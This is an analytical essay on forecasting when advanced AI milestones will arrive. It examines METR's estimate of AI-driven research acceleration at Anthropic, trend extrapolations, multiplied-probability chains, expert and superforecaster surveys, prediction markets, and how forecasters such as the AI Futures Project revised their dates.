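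A faster rate doesn't show that AI caused the acceleration. METR was confident that growth in training compute could not explain it, and thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. For October 2026, it guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, "perhaps" about 80%.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." As 新智元 reports, the public version shows how internal models scored, but not the estimates of algorithmic progress, the key research inputs, or the evidence for ruling out training compute. A reader can compare the 1.9 with a published curve, but has to rely on METR's judgement for the 80%. METR had at least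 seen the evidence, took no payment, and could disclose that Anthropic had made cuts.

Lifland and colleagues combined the two estimates. A rate of 1.9 is 0.9 above normal, and 80% of 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone was making progress roughly 1.7 times as fast as before. This result is uncertain because both estimates are. If AI caused only half of the acceleration, the answer is about 1.45. If AI caused 80% of it but the rate was 1.4, as METR estimated from all developers' models, the answer is about 1.3.

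The group then estimated when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive, using several simple extrapolations and a version of its full model.

| Method | Date | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent pace of progress until AI's research judgement is good enough | July or September 2027, depending on how uncertainty is handled | Measured test scores, and a guess at how they relate to research judgement |
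| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 | Self-reports |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 | A graph that Anthropic published |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on the index | July or December 2027 | December if staff reports are accurate, July if all meaningful automation came in the past year |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027 | The assumption that better software alone can keep progress accelerating |
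| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7x estimate | February 2027 (median) | The 1.7x estimate and the model's other settings |

Most of these dates fall in 2027, but several methods use the same index or the same kind of staff reports, so an error in either would change several dates. The first three methods also leave out any further acceleration as AI automates more of the work. If their inputs are right and the acceleration continues, their dates will be too late.

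The February 2027 date has an odd basis. Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that in August even their most aggressive model, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7x or more in November 2026. To get the new date, they kept the model and discarded the runs that didn't match the estimate. The forecast therefore comes from a small minority of runs of a model that had just performed badly. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2x in May 2026, the predicted date moved later. They looked for faults in the model but reached no firm conclusion about what went wrong.

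Such a surprise can mean that either the model or the new estimate is wrong, and some readers suspected the estimate. In a comment added in November 2026 to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out that OpenAI's rate of progress had roughly doubled too, when it introduced reasoning models in 2024. Nobody credited AI coding agents for that, because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's rate may have doubled in late 2025 because it began training reasoning models on a large scale later than OpenAI did. If so, each company got one increase in speed, which gives no reason to expect another.

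The shape of the curve is also debatable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, granted that the public models alone could fit a one-time jump with Mythos and no lasting change in pace, but thought the internal models ruled that out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate fitted it quite well. Such growth is still a large acceleration, but someone who counts the jump as part of the trend will extrapolate too steeply.

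Another check is to estimate how much AI would have to help researchers to produce such an acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasoned that algorithms are only one source of progress, so doubling the overall rate requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. Better algorithms in turn depend on both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or about four to nine times. Allowing for ideas getting harder to find, she estimated that labour would have to speed up roughly 10x.

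Anthropic's employees informally reported about 12x, which seems to support Cotra's estimate. But in August Kokotajlo had put the coding speed-up at 2x, which at his growth rate would have reached only about 2.5x by November. If Cotra is right, his starting figure was much too low, but if he was nearly right, something other than AI must explain much of the acceleration. Cotra called her number very uncertain, and the employees' figure supports it only as far as their self-reports are reliable.

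Even people with access to the internal data read it differently. Anthropic's safety policy sets a warning threshold for AI-driven acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. Both organizations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold, but METR thought it plausible that they already had.

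### Multiplying the steps

Trend extrapolation tends to give early dates because it assumes only that one trend will continue. Some forecasters instead list the steps needed to reach the milestone, estimate the chance of each, and multiply. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) took this approach in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, written for an essay contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. They interpreted the contest's definition of AGI as AI that does nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for under $25 an hour and is already in use on a large scale.

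| What has to happen by 2043 | Chance, given the steps above | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
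| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 0.4% |
| A severe depression doesn't derail progress | 95% | 0.4% |

The product of these ten probabilities is 0.4%, although none of them looks extreme and most are above 50%. Critics of such calculations say that a long chain almost guarantees a low result, because people hesitate to call any uncertain step 95% likely and each added step lowers the product. Ten steps at 80% each give 11%, and ten at 90% give 35%.

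The chain can also understate the total probability in two ways. It may leave out alternative routes, so that a step looks necessary when AI could get round it. The forecaster may also forget that each probability should assume the earlier steps have succeeded. Suppose cheap AI and rapid chip production each have a 50% chance on their own, which gives 25% when multiplied. But cheap AI would give investors a strong reason to build chip factories, and if that raised the chance of rapid chip production to 90%, the chance of both would be 45%.

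Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated these criticisms. They conceded that a framework with ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but denied making either mistake. They argued that their steps are general enough to cover many kinds of algorithm. They had also adjusted the later probabilities to assume success in the earlier steps, raising some and lowering others. They reasoned that a world close to AGI would build factories and power stations much faster than today's, but would also face higher risks of war and regulation. They invited sceptics to substitute their own numbers and predicted that few would get above 10%.

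This is better evidence that the estimate was made carefully than that its numbers are right. Without the five possible derailments, the total is still only about 1%, so the conclusion depends mainly on the first five rows, and above all on the 16% for cost. The authors reached that figure by comparing the computing power of the human brain with their forecast of how cheap hardware would become. They guessed that there was an 80% chance AGI would need between one ten-thousandth and ten thousand times the brain's computing power. They also doubted that AI would speed up hardware progress much, because chips are approaching physical limits. In the AI Futures Model, AI speeds up its own development mostly through better algorithms, which would reduce the computing power needed. A forecaster who finds that plausible should raise the 16%, and perhaps the probabilities in the first two rows.

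The paper's milestone is also much harder to reach than Lifland and colleagues'. An AI that replaced every researcher at an AI company but cost $1,000 an hour would meet their milestone but not the paper's, though such an AI would presumably make several of the steps more likely.

The second half of the table is useful even to someone who rejects the first. Its five rows together give only a 38% chance that nothing derails progress by 2043. Forecasts that assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible leave out most of these obstacles, so an unconditional forecast has to add them back. Spreading the risk evenly over the paper's twenty years gives a crude estimate of about a 5% chance of derailment each year. This makes little difference to a forecast for 2027 but a large difference to one for 2040.

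## Asking experts and forecasters for a date

Most dates worked out from trends depend on thresholds and growth rates chosen by a handful of people. Survey organisers instead ask hundreds or thousands of people to give a date directly, weighing the evidence however they like, so one person's mistake matters less. But the organisers' choices about whom to ask, how to word the question and how to combine conflicting answers can shift the published date by decades.

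### From three answers to a curve

The research project AI Impacts has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 round produced the dates of 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) explain the method in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They wrote to researchers who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals in the previous year, and 2,778 took part.

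For each milestone, respondents gave three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. The researchers fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with two parameters and often a long tail, to each person's three points. This gave them a probability for every year. They then averaged all the respondents' probabilities for each year. The dates of 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations are the years in which this average reaches 50%. It reaches 10% in 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations.

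A curve with two parameters can't always pass through three points. Adamczewski found that most of the fits were acceptable but some badly distorted people's answers. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. When Adamczewski used more flexible curves that matched every answer exactly, the combined result hardly changed, so the fitting matters much less than the wording and the averaging.

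The 2023 figures record what researchers thought a year after ChatGPT appeared. They had already moved a long way from the 2022 figures, which put the date for all tasks at 2060. That date had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. In October 2025, AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods still described the 2024 results as coming soon. They have since appeared in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose subtitle includes the words "sooner than we thought", which suggests another move towards earlier dates. A survey this large takes so long to process that its answers can be well over a year old when they come out.

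### The same question in two forms

ESPAI either gives respondents a probability and asks for a year (fixed-probabilities) or gives them a year and asks for a probability (fixed-years). AI Impacts assigned each respondent to one form at random, so a large difference between the two groups' answers must come from the wording. These were the median answers in 2023 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

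| Fixed probability | Median answer | Fixed year | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance | 5 years | Within 10 years | 10% |
| 50% chance | 20 years | Within 20 years | 30% |
| 90% chance | 50 years | Within 40 years | 50% |

The first group gave the milestone a 50% chance within 20 years, while the second gave it a 30% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 40. After fitting and averaging, the two groups' 50% dates were 17 and 34 years away, or roughly 2040 and 2057. The published date of 2047 is a compromise that weights both forms equally.

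Fixed-years questions also produced later dates in the earlier rounds, but Grace and colleagues don't know which form is more accurate. The later dates may be partly due to people who doubt the milestone will ever arrive. They can easily answer 0% when asked for a probability, but when asked for the year of a 50% chance, they have to leave the box empty or write an enormous number. A few people evidently wrote enormous numbers, since the average answer to that question was 1,310 years, against a median of 20.

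Anyone comparing two surveys should therefore check that they asked the question in the same form. If one survey asked respondents for a year and a later one asked them for probabilities, the forecast date could appear to move 17 years later even though nobody had changed their mind.

The gap between tasks and occupations is larger still, and it has appeared in all three rounds from 2016 to 2023. This is odd because occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every job. Grace and colleagues offer several possible reasons. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder. Some people may also have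 thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or given the date when employers would replace workers, although both questions were only about feasibility.

None of these explanations has been confirmed. If respondents were thinking about adoption, 2116 could be a reasonable answer to a question they weren't asked. If the order of the questions caused the gap, at least one of the two dates reflects the questionnaire's design more than what respondents believed beforehand.

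### Combining people who disagree

Suppose three experts give a milestone a 5%, 10% and 90% chance of arriving by 2040, and a 10%, 95% and 99% chance of arriving by 2100. The mean rises from 35% to 68%, while the median rises from 10% to 95%. An expert who disagrees with the other two pulls the mean toward their own estimate, but how far away that estimate is has little effect on the median, so the median starts lower, ends higher and looks more confident.

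Adamczewski found the same pattern for every ESPAI milestone he plotted. He preferred the median, partly because it gives the same curve whether one combines the probabilities for each year or the years for each probability. Averaging the years doesn't work because a few huge answers dominate the mean, which was about 784,000 years for a 50% chance of automating all occupations.

Another method multiplies the experts' odds together and takes the nth root, where n is the number of experts. This gives very confident answers more weight than averaging probabilities does. Forecasts of 1% and 10% combine to 3.2%, and forecasts of 0.1% and 10% combine to 1.0%, while the ordinary means are 5.5% and 5.05%. The extra weight is an advantage if the person who said 0.1% had good reasons, but a drawback if they were merely overconfident. Adamczewski could not apply this method to ESPAI because many of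 the fitted curves were practically at 0% or 100%, and a single such value determines the whole result.

He also combined the answers about tasks and occupations, since newspapers had reported the earlier date for tasks far more often. Together, the two changes moved the year of a 50% chance from 2047 to 2073 without any new answers. He rated his confidence that the median was an improvement as "very low", even though it had a large effect on the numbers.

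This is a good reason to quote a range. On the original curve for tasks, the chance reached 20% in 2031 and 80% in 2110, and a reader who saw only 2047 would not guess either year. The corresponding years for occupations were 2051 and 2843. Adamczewski's combined range of 2048 to 2103 is narrower, but it describes a typical expert's uncertainty and leaves out the disagreement between experts, so he recommended reporting that disagreement as well. A quarter of the experts put the chance of automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%.

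The experts were deeply divided on occupations. One large group put the chance by 2080 or 2100 close to zero and another put it close to certainty, so a median that falls between them represents the view of few experts.

### Who answers

Even a well-designed survey can give misleading results if the people who reply differ from those who don't. Sarma and colleagues warn that expert surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. About 15% of the people invited to the 2023 ESPAI took part, which AI Impacts considers normal or good for this kind of survey. To avoid attracting people with strong views, AI Impacts paid respondents and described the subject in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress".

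AI Impacts also looked up details of people who had not replied. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average, and those who did respond expected machines to outperform people at every task 11 years earlier than the others did. Correcting for their lower response rate would make the forecast date earlier. But this check can't cover traits that nobody can look up, such as optimism about AI.

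Surveying a different group can give a very different answer. In a survey described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, half of the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence, ESPAI's name for the milestone about tasks, by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. Epoch AI described them, with some simplification, as junior AI professionals with views common among people who work on AI safety. They were surveyed later than the ESPAI researchers, which may explain part of the gap. Neither group had shown that it could forecast such things. Grace and colleagues say their own respondents are experts in AI research, not in AI forecasting.

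### A panel that answers repeatedly

LEAP, the panel behind the 2050 date for AGI, deals with some of these problems by questioning superforecasters and the public as well as experts. Superforecasters are people selected for their excellent record on short-range, mostly geopolitical questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the project is due to run for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project's first report, describes monthly surveys that also record people's reasons for their views. Because the same people return, researchers can tell whether results changed because people changed their minds or because different people replied. By spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters had answered both the first and eighth waves of questions.

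In the eighth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. These dates are later than the trends in the previous section imply. The best measured horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, so reaching eight hours takes about 2.4 doublings. Even at the slower rate of seven months per doubling, that would happen by September 2027. The median expert must have expected the trend to slow down or given it little weight. Superforecasters were closer to the trend here, although they had underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months more than the experts had (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

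In the same wave, the experts' median date for AGI was 2050, assuming that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Multiplying the conditional probabilities by the 80% chance of such agreement gives a rough overall forecast.

| By | Chance, if it happens before 2100 | Rough overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

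If the probability rises steadily between 2050 and 2065, the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047, which implies an overall chance of about 40% by that year.

These products are only approximate, because the median answers to two questions may come from different people. Suppose three experts give AGI a 60%, 80% and 100% chance of arriving before 2100 and, assuming it does, a 50%, 20% and 90% chance, respectively, of arriving by 2050. The two medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the experts' individual chances of AGI by 2050 are 30%, 16% and 90%, with a median of 30%. If the first and third experts swapped their answers to the second question, the two medians would stay the same, but the median chance of AGI by 2050 would be 50%. Getting an exact figure requires multiplying each person's answers before taking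 the median.

The institute's summary gives two definitions of AGI. The one in the main text refers to a 90th-percentile professional and includes a limit on cost. The one in a footnote sets a higher standard, a system that outperforms the *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, and has no cost limit. Anyone quoting 2050 should say which definition they mean. LEAP is also a three-year project, so someone would have to keep the panel going for decades to hold the vote that settles the question.

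### How a share of votes became a probability

LEAP's first report contained a mistake about another vote. Panellists read three scenarios for AI in 2030 (slow, moderate and rapid progress) and estimated what percentage of the panel would choose each one at the end of 2030 as the best match for reality. The average expert expected 23% to choose the rapid scenario. The institute's announcement misreported this as "a 23% chance" that the scenario would happen.

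The share of votes a panellist expects a scenario to get can be very different from the chance she gives it of winning the vote. One panellist might be certain that progress will be moderate but expect 23% of her colleagues to see it as rapid. Another might think there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone will call it rapid, and otherwise expect no votes for that option. Both could give 23% as the expected share, although the first thinks the rapid scenario has no chance of winning the vote and the second thinks it has a 23% chance.

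A critic raised the problem in November 2025 in a forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*. One of the report's authors at first defended the use of probabilities, explaining that asking people to predict the panel's verdict made it possible to reward accuracy on a question with no objective answer. After another commentator, titotal, also pressed the point, the institute corrected the report and the announcement. By 2 December, both stated that the average expert thought 23% of panellists would say that AI most closely matched the rapid scenario.

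The AGI question doesn't have this fault. The 80% answer is a probability, though it is the probability that more than half the panel will vote in agreement.

The critic also raised an objection that the correction did not address. Even the slow scenario had AI handling about half of all eight-hour freelance software jobs, and household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Panellists had no option with less progress, and the label "slow" may have raised their expectations. The report's author replied that panellists only had to choose the best match, so the slow option also covered anything slower, and that some people thought AI had already reached it. Nobody can tell how much the labels affected the answers without giving a random half of the panel a second version of the question.

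### Forecasting platforms and markets

Forecasting platforms publish dates that change from day to day. On Metaculus, one of the largest, anyone can forecast when an event will happen by spreading probability over the possible dates. The site combines these forecasts, giving more weight to recent ones, and usually displays the median. Once the date is known, users gain or lose points according to how much probability they put near it.

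The critic of LEAP used one of these dates as evidence. In December 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for household robots that could do various chores was mid-2032, a year and a half after the deadline in LEAP's slow scenario. This supports the complaint that the scenario was demanding, but less strongly than it seems to, because the two descriptions of the robots may not match and the median still leaves a fair chance of such robots by the end of 2030.

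Prediction markets use money instead of points. A typical contract pays $1 if an event happens by a stated date and nothing if it doesn't. If the contract costs 50 cents, someone who thinks the event is 70% likely can expect to profit by buying it, and enough such purchases push the price up. People therefore read the price as a probability. One contract gives the probability for only one deadline, but several with different deadlines can give a median date. Prices of 26 cents for the end of 2028 and 50 cents for the end of 2030 would imply a median at the end of 2030, with a 24% chance that the event happens in the two years between.

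Prediction markets work less well for distant dates because traders have to tie up their money. To a trader who could earn 4% a year elsewhere, a dollar paid at the end of 2040, fourteen years from now, is worth about 58 cents today. If she thinks an event is 70% likely, a contract that pays $1 at the end of 2040 if it happens is worth 70% of that to her, or 40 cents. The opposite contract, which pays if the event doesn't happen, is worth 17 cents to her. The market prices of the two contracts add up to about $1, so the second falls below 17 cents only when the first rises above 83. When the first trades between 40 and 83 cents, she has no reason to buy either, and the price doesn't reflect what she knows. For a contract that pays out in one year, that range is only 67 to 71 cents.

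An exchange can narrow the gap by paying interest on the money it holds. Traders can also sell before the deadline, but a trader who plans to do that is forecasting what other traders will think when she sells. AGI may also change what the winnings are worth. A trader who expects AGI to make everyone rich, or to destroy the financial system, has little reason to hold a contract that pays $1 when it arrives, however likely she thinks it is. The price would then be lower than the probability she believes in.

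Forecasting for points on Metaculus doesn't tie up any money, but a forecaster may not care much about a score that arrives in 2045. LEAP's AGI question could stay open until 2100. Organisers can add questions that resolve sooner, as LEAP did when it asked what METR's 80% time horizon would be at the end of 2026. Such questions reward careful work within months, but someone who predicts the next eight months of AI well may be no better than anyone else at predicting 2050.

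## Revising a date as the years pass

Nobody can score a forecast for 2050 any time soon, but forecasters restate their dates every few months, and outsiders can judge the changes. Some of the movement in a date follows simply from time passing without the event, although many people distrust a date that keeps moving later. Outsiders have to subtract that part before they can judge whether the forecaster had good reasons for the rest.

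### What an uneventful year does to a date

Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 50% chance of arriving within four years. She also thinks its hazard rate, the chance that it arrives in the coming year if it hasn't arrived yet, is the same every year. The chance of getting through each year without the milestone is then 84.1%, because 0.841⁴ is about 0.5. The hazard rate is therefore 15.9%.

If two years pass without the milestone being reached and she learns nothing else, the hazard rate is still 15.9%, and the chance for the remaining two years is 1 − 0.841², or 29%. Her median date is again four years ahead. A median that started at the end of 2030 is now at the end of 2032, although she hasn't changed her mind about anything. A critic who complains that the milestone is "always four years away" has described her view correctly, but hasn't shown that she is acting in bad faith.

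This defence gets weaker with time. By her own figures, the chance of twelve uneventful years was only one in eight, and the chance of twenty was one in 32. Well before then, she should suspect that the hazard rate is lower than she thought.

The hazard rate may also change from year to year. All three forecasts below start with a 50% chance within four years.

| Hazard rate in each year | Chance for years three and four, after two uneventful years | How much later the median is by then |
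|---|---|---|
| 15.9% every year | 29% | Two years |
| 5%, 10%, 20%, 27%, 35% | 42% | About five months |
| 30%, 15%, 10%, 7%, then 5% a year | 16% | About ten years |

A rising hazard rate suits a forecaster who thinks the milestone needs more computing power than anyone has yet, and that companies are getting closer to that amount. She expected the first two years to pass without the milestone, so her date should hardly move when they do. If it moves two years later anyway, something other than the passing of those years must explain the change.

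A falling rate suits someone who thinks that today's methods will either work soon or not work at all. Each year without the milestone makes the second possibility more likely and can push her forecast date back by much more than a year. The long-tailed forecast in the opening section would shift in the same way. Its median was the end of 2030, but if the milestone hadn't arrived by the end of 2032, the median would be 2044.

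### Seventy years without success

A forecaster with no idea of the hazard rate can estimate it from the waiting time alone, using a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. The rule starts by treating every yearly chance of success between 0 and 100% as equally likely, then adjusts for each year without success. After *n* such years, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(*n* + 2), which is the share of successes after adding one success and one failure to the record.

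People usually date AI research from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, so 70 years have passed without AGI. Laplace's rule gives a 1/72 chance of AGI in the next year. The chance of four more years without it is 71/72 × 72/73 × 73/74 × 74/75, which simplifies to 71/75, so the chance of AGI within four years is 5.3%.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, identified two problems with this calculation. Applied in 1956, it would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten, which is too high for a very ambitious research project. The result also depends on an arbitrary unit of time, since counting in months instead of years raises the ten-year figure from 91% to 99%.

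Davidson kept the method but replaced the 50% with a starting chance based on how long other ambitious technologies had taken, including eleven examples with a median of 75 years, and how rarely inventions transform work and society. He chose 1 in 300 for the first year and considered anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 reasonable. He called the result a semi-informative prior, meaning a starting probability that uses some general knowledge but no evidence about how close AGI is.

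If the chance of building AGI starts at 1 in 300 per year, then after 70 years of failure it is 1 in 370 for the next year and about 1.1% for the next four years. These estimates are low mainly because the starting chance was low, since the 70 years of failure reduced it only slightly. Davidson therefore concluded that the failure to build AGI so far is not strong evidence against building it soon.

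He also questioned whether calendar years are the right unit. If success depends on effort, a year in which thousands of people work on AI should count for more than a year in the 1960s. Counting years gave a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Counting growth in the total work done by researchers gave 8%, and counting growth in the computing power used to develop AI gave 15%, because he expected both to grow quickly. His overall estimate was 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

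Both methods deliberately leave out what AI can already do and how fast it is improving. Davidson listed this as a weakness, and in 2021 he thought it made his near-term probabilities too high, because the best systems were still far from AGI. The same omission could now make them too low. A forecaster might think recent progress is ten times as likely if AGI is less than four years away as it is if AGI is further off or never comes. Multiplying the odds by ten raises Laplace's 5.3% to 36% and Davidson's 1.1% to 10%. With a multiplier of a hundred, the results are 85% and 52%. People who disagree about AGI by 2030 mostly disagree about that multiplier, and 70 years without AGI provide little evidence about its size.

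Davidson's later work shows that evidence about inputs can change a forecast substantially. He built a model of AI development that put AGI in 2040 with the settings he chose. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected, and entering the newer data moved the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. By contrast, one more year without AGI lowers the probability of AGI within four years under Laplace's rule only from 5.33% to 5.26%.

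### Predicting one's own next change

New evidence should change a forecast, but a forecaster can't know in advance what the evidence will be. She should therefore be unable to predict the direction of her next change, which suggests a test of honest revision that requires no opinion about AI. If she expects to move her date forward next spring, she already has a reason to move it now.

Joe Carlsmith points out in a 2023 essay on changing one's mind about AI risk that this version is slightly too strict. The direction of the change can be predictable, as long as the *average* change is zero. For example, the forecaster with the constant hazard rate knows there is an 84% chance that the coming year will be uneventful, in which case her probability for the original four-year deadline will fall from 50% to 41%. But there is also a 16% chance that the milestone arrives and her probability jumps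 to 100%. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is still 50%.

By the same reasoning, as Carlsmith shows, a forecaster should see at most a one in *x* chance that her probability will grow *x*-fold. Someone who gives AGI by 2030 a 2% chance, but would say 20% if AI agents could run a research project for a month, must think there is at most a 10% chance of seeing such agents before then. If she thinks they are more likely than that, her 2% is already too low.

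Carlsmith noticed that he had made this kind of mistake. He had put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then at 65%. Those figures implied that he would put the risk at only about 8% when he saw such AI, but he realised that he would be much more worried than that.

Outsiders can apply a statistical version of the test if a forecaster publishes probabilities. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) add up the squared changes in a forecaster's probability. For a rational forecaster who starts at *p*, the total should on average equal *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 for someone who starts at 50%. If the total exceeds 2.69, an outsider can reject with 95% confidence the hypothesis that the forecaster is updating rationally. A forecaster who swung between 30% and 70% every quarter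 would pass that limit in a little over four years. Augenblick and Rabin applied their method to more than 3,000 people forecasting geopolitical events and found 20% more movement than the forecasters' gains in certainty justified.

But this test can't detect a slow drift in one direction, because the squares of small changes are tiny. It also doesn't work on dates. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a rational person could produce any series of average forecasts, however wildly it jumps, if the possible outcomes are spread widely enough. Waiting alone also usually pushes a median date later. A forecaster who wants others to check her revisions should therefore publish her probability for the same year each time.

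A simpler check is to count how many revisions go in each direction. If a forecaster's revisions, after allowing for the passage of time, are equally likely to go either way, five in a row will go the same way about 6% of the time. Such a run is suspicious because people who react too slowly to evidence tend to make several small revisions in the same direction instead of one large one. But among twenty forecasters without this fault, each making five revisions, it is more likely than not that at least one will have such a run. Runs are also more common when most news leads to a small change one way and rare news leads to a large change the other way.

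### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project has published enough dates to try these tests on. It defines AGI as AI that can match or beat the best human experts at almost every kind of mental work. An automated coder is a narrower milestone that should come sooner than AGI. In the group's model, a superhuman AI researcher comes after the automated coder.

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
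|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| Winter 2025–26 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 |

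Kokotajlo's AGI date moved about two and a half years later in the nine months to January 2026. With a constant hazard rate, nine months passing without AGI would have moved it by only nine months. Much of the rest came from corrections to the AI Futures Project's model. With Lifland's settings, the December 2025 version put the arrival of a superhuman coder (a slightly more demanding milestone than the automated coder) up to five years later than the April version had. The group attributed about two of those years to smaller benefits from partly automated research. The old model did not account for improvements getting harder to find, and it contained a bug. Slower growth in computing power and staff added about a year, and the need for computing power to run experiments added about another. Only the remaining year came from new estimates of other quantities, partly because AI had progressed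 more slowly than expected on one measure.

Newspapers reported the change as a retreat. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* said Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom", with autonomous coding now likely in the early 2030s instead of 2027 and superintelligence in 2034. It did mention that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of his colleagues expected later dates.

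In its reply of 27 January 2026, the AI Futures Project said it had never been confident that AGI would arrive in 2027. It also objected that several papers had attributed the default dates on the model's website to Kokotajlo, when they came from Lifland's settings. It conceded that it had not displayed its medians prominently, and changed the default.

The launch announcement supports the group on the main point. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by one of the scenario's authors, gave Kokotajlo's later median and said that others on the team expected later dates. The team kept 2027 partly "because it would be annoying to change". The post suggested reading the scenario as "80th percentile fast", meaning that about four in five possible futures would be slower. But naming a scenario after a year invites people to treat that year as the forecast. Describing the choice of dates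 in an August 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland still left open whether "most likely" had meant "the median or the mode or whatever".

The papers were right that the dates had moved later, but it was wrong to conclude that they would keep doing so, because all three revisions in 2026 moved them earlier. By August, Kokotajlo's date for an automated coder was about seven months earlier than it had been in April. The four and a half months that had passed could alone have pushed the date later by up to that much, so the new evidence and modelling moved it earlier by as much as nearly a year.

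Part of that shift may come from a change in the question. In August the AI Futures Project decided that all its forecasts would assume development goes as fast as technically feasible. It admitted it had not been clear about this before, and that some of its forecasters had already been assuming this.

One revision looks bad by the strict test. On 30 December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that he had private information pointing to somewhat earlier dates and that he expected his next update to go in that direction, which it did three months later. If that information had already moved his expected date earlier, his December forecast should have included it. The forecast would be defensible if he thought a small move to an earlier date was likely and a large move to a later date was less likely, but he didn't say so.

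Lifland handled a predictable change better. In April 2025 his model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but he published 2030 because he suspected the model contained mistakes he hadn't found. The December 2025 corrections moved the model's date later, as he had expected. He added time to the new model's date for the same reason, but then moved his dates earlier because of evidence from 2026. That doesn't show the adjustment was unreasonable when he made it.

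His older record contains a longer run, in which his median date for AGI moved earlier five times, from 2060 in 2021 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and finally 2031 in April 2025. The passage of time without AGI would have pushed the dates later, so he had probably been updating too slowly. He has said that in the early years he discounted short forecasts because people who work on AI safety tend to favour them, and that in 2022 he had badly underestimated progress on two tests of AI. Kokotajlo's changes since April 2025 look less unusual. His dates moved later three times and then earlier three times, and six coin tosses would switch between heads and tails no more than once about 19% of the time.

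The November 2026 revision was the most abrupt. In August, Lifland's median for an automated coder was January 2030. In November he forecast a superhuman researcher in 2027, which implies an automated coder by then too, so his date for the coder became at least two years earlier in less than three months. The main reason was METR's report on Anthropic, which described an acceleration that even Kokotajlo's model had given less than a 4% chance. A well-calibrated forecaster will be surprised like that about once in 25 forecasts, so one such surprise doesn't prove that the August forecast was careless.

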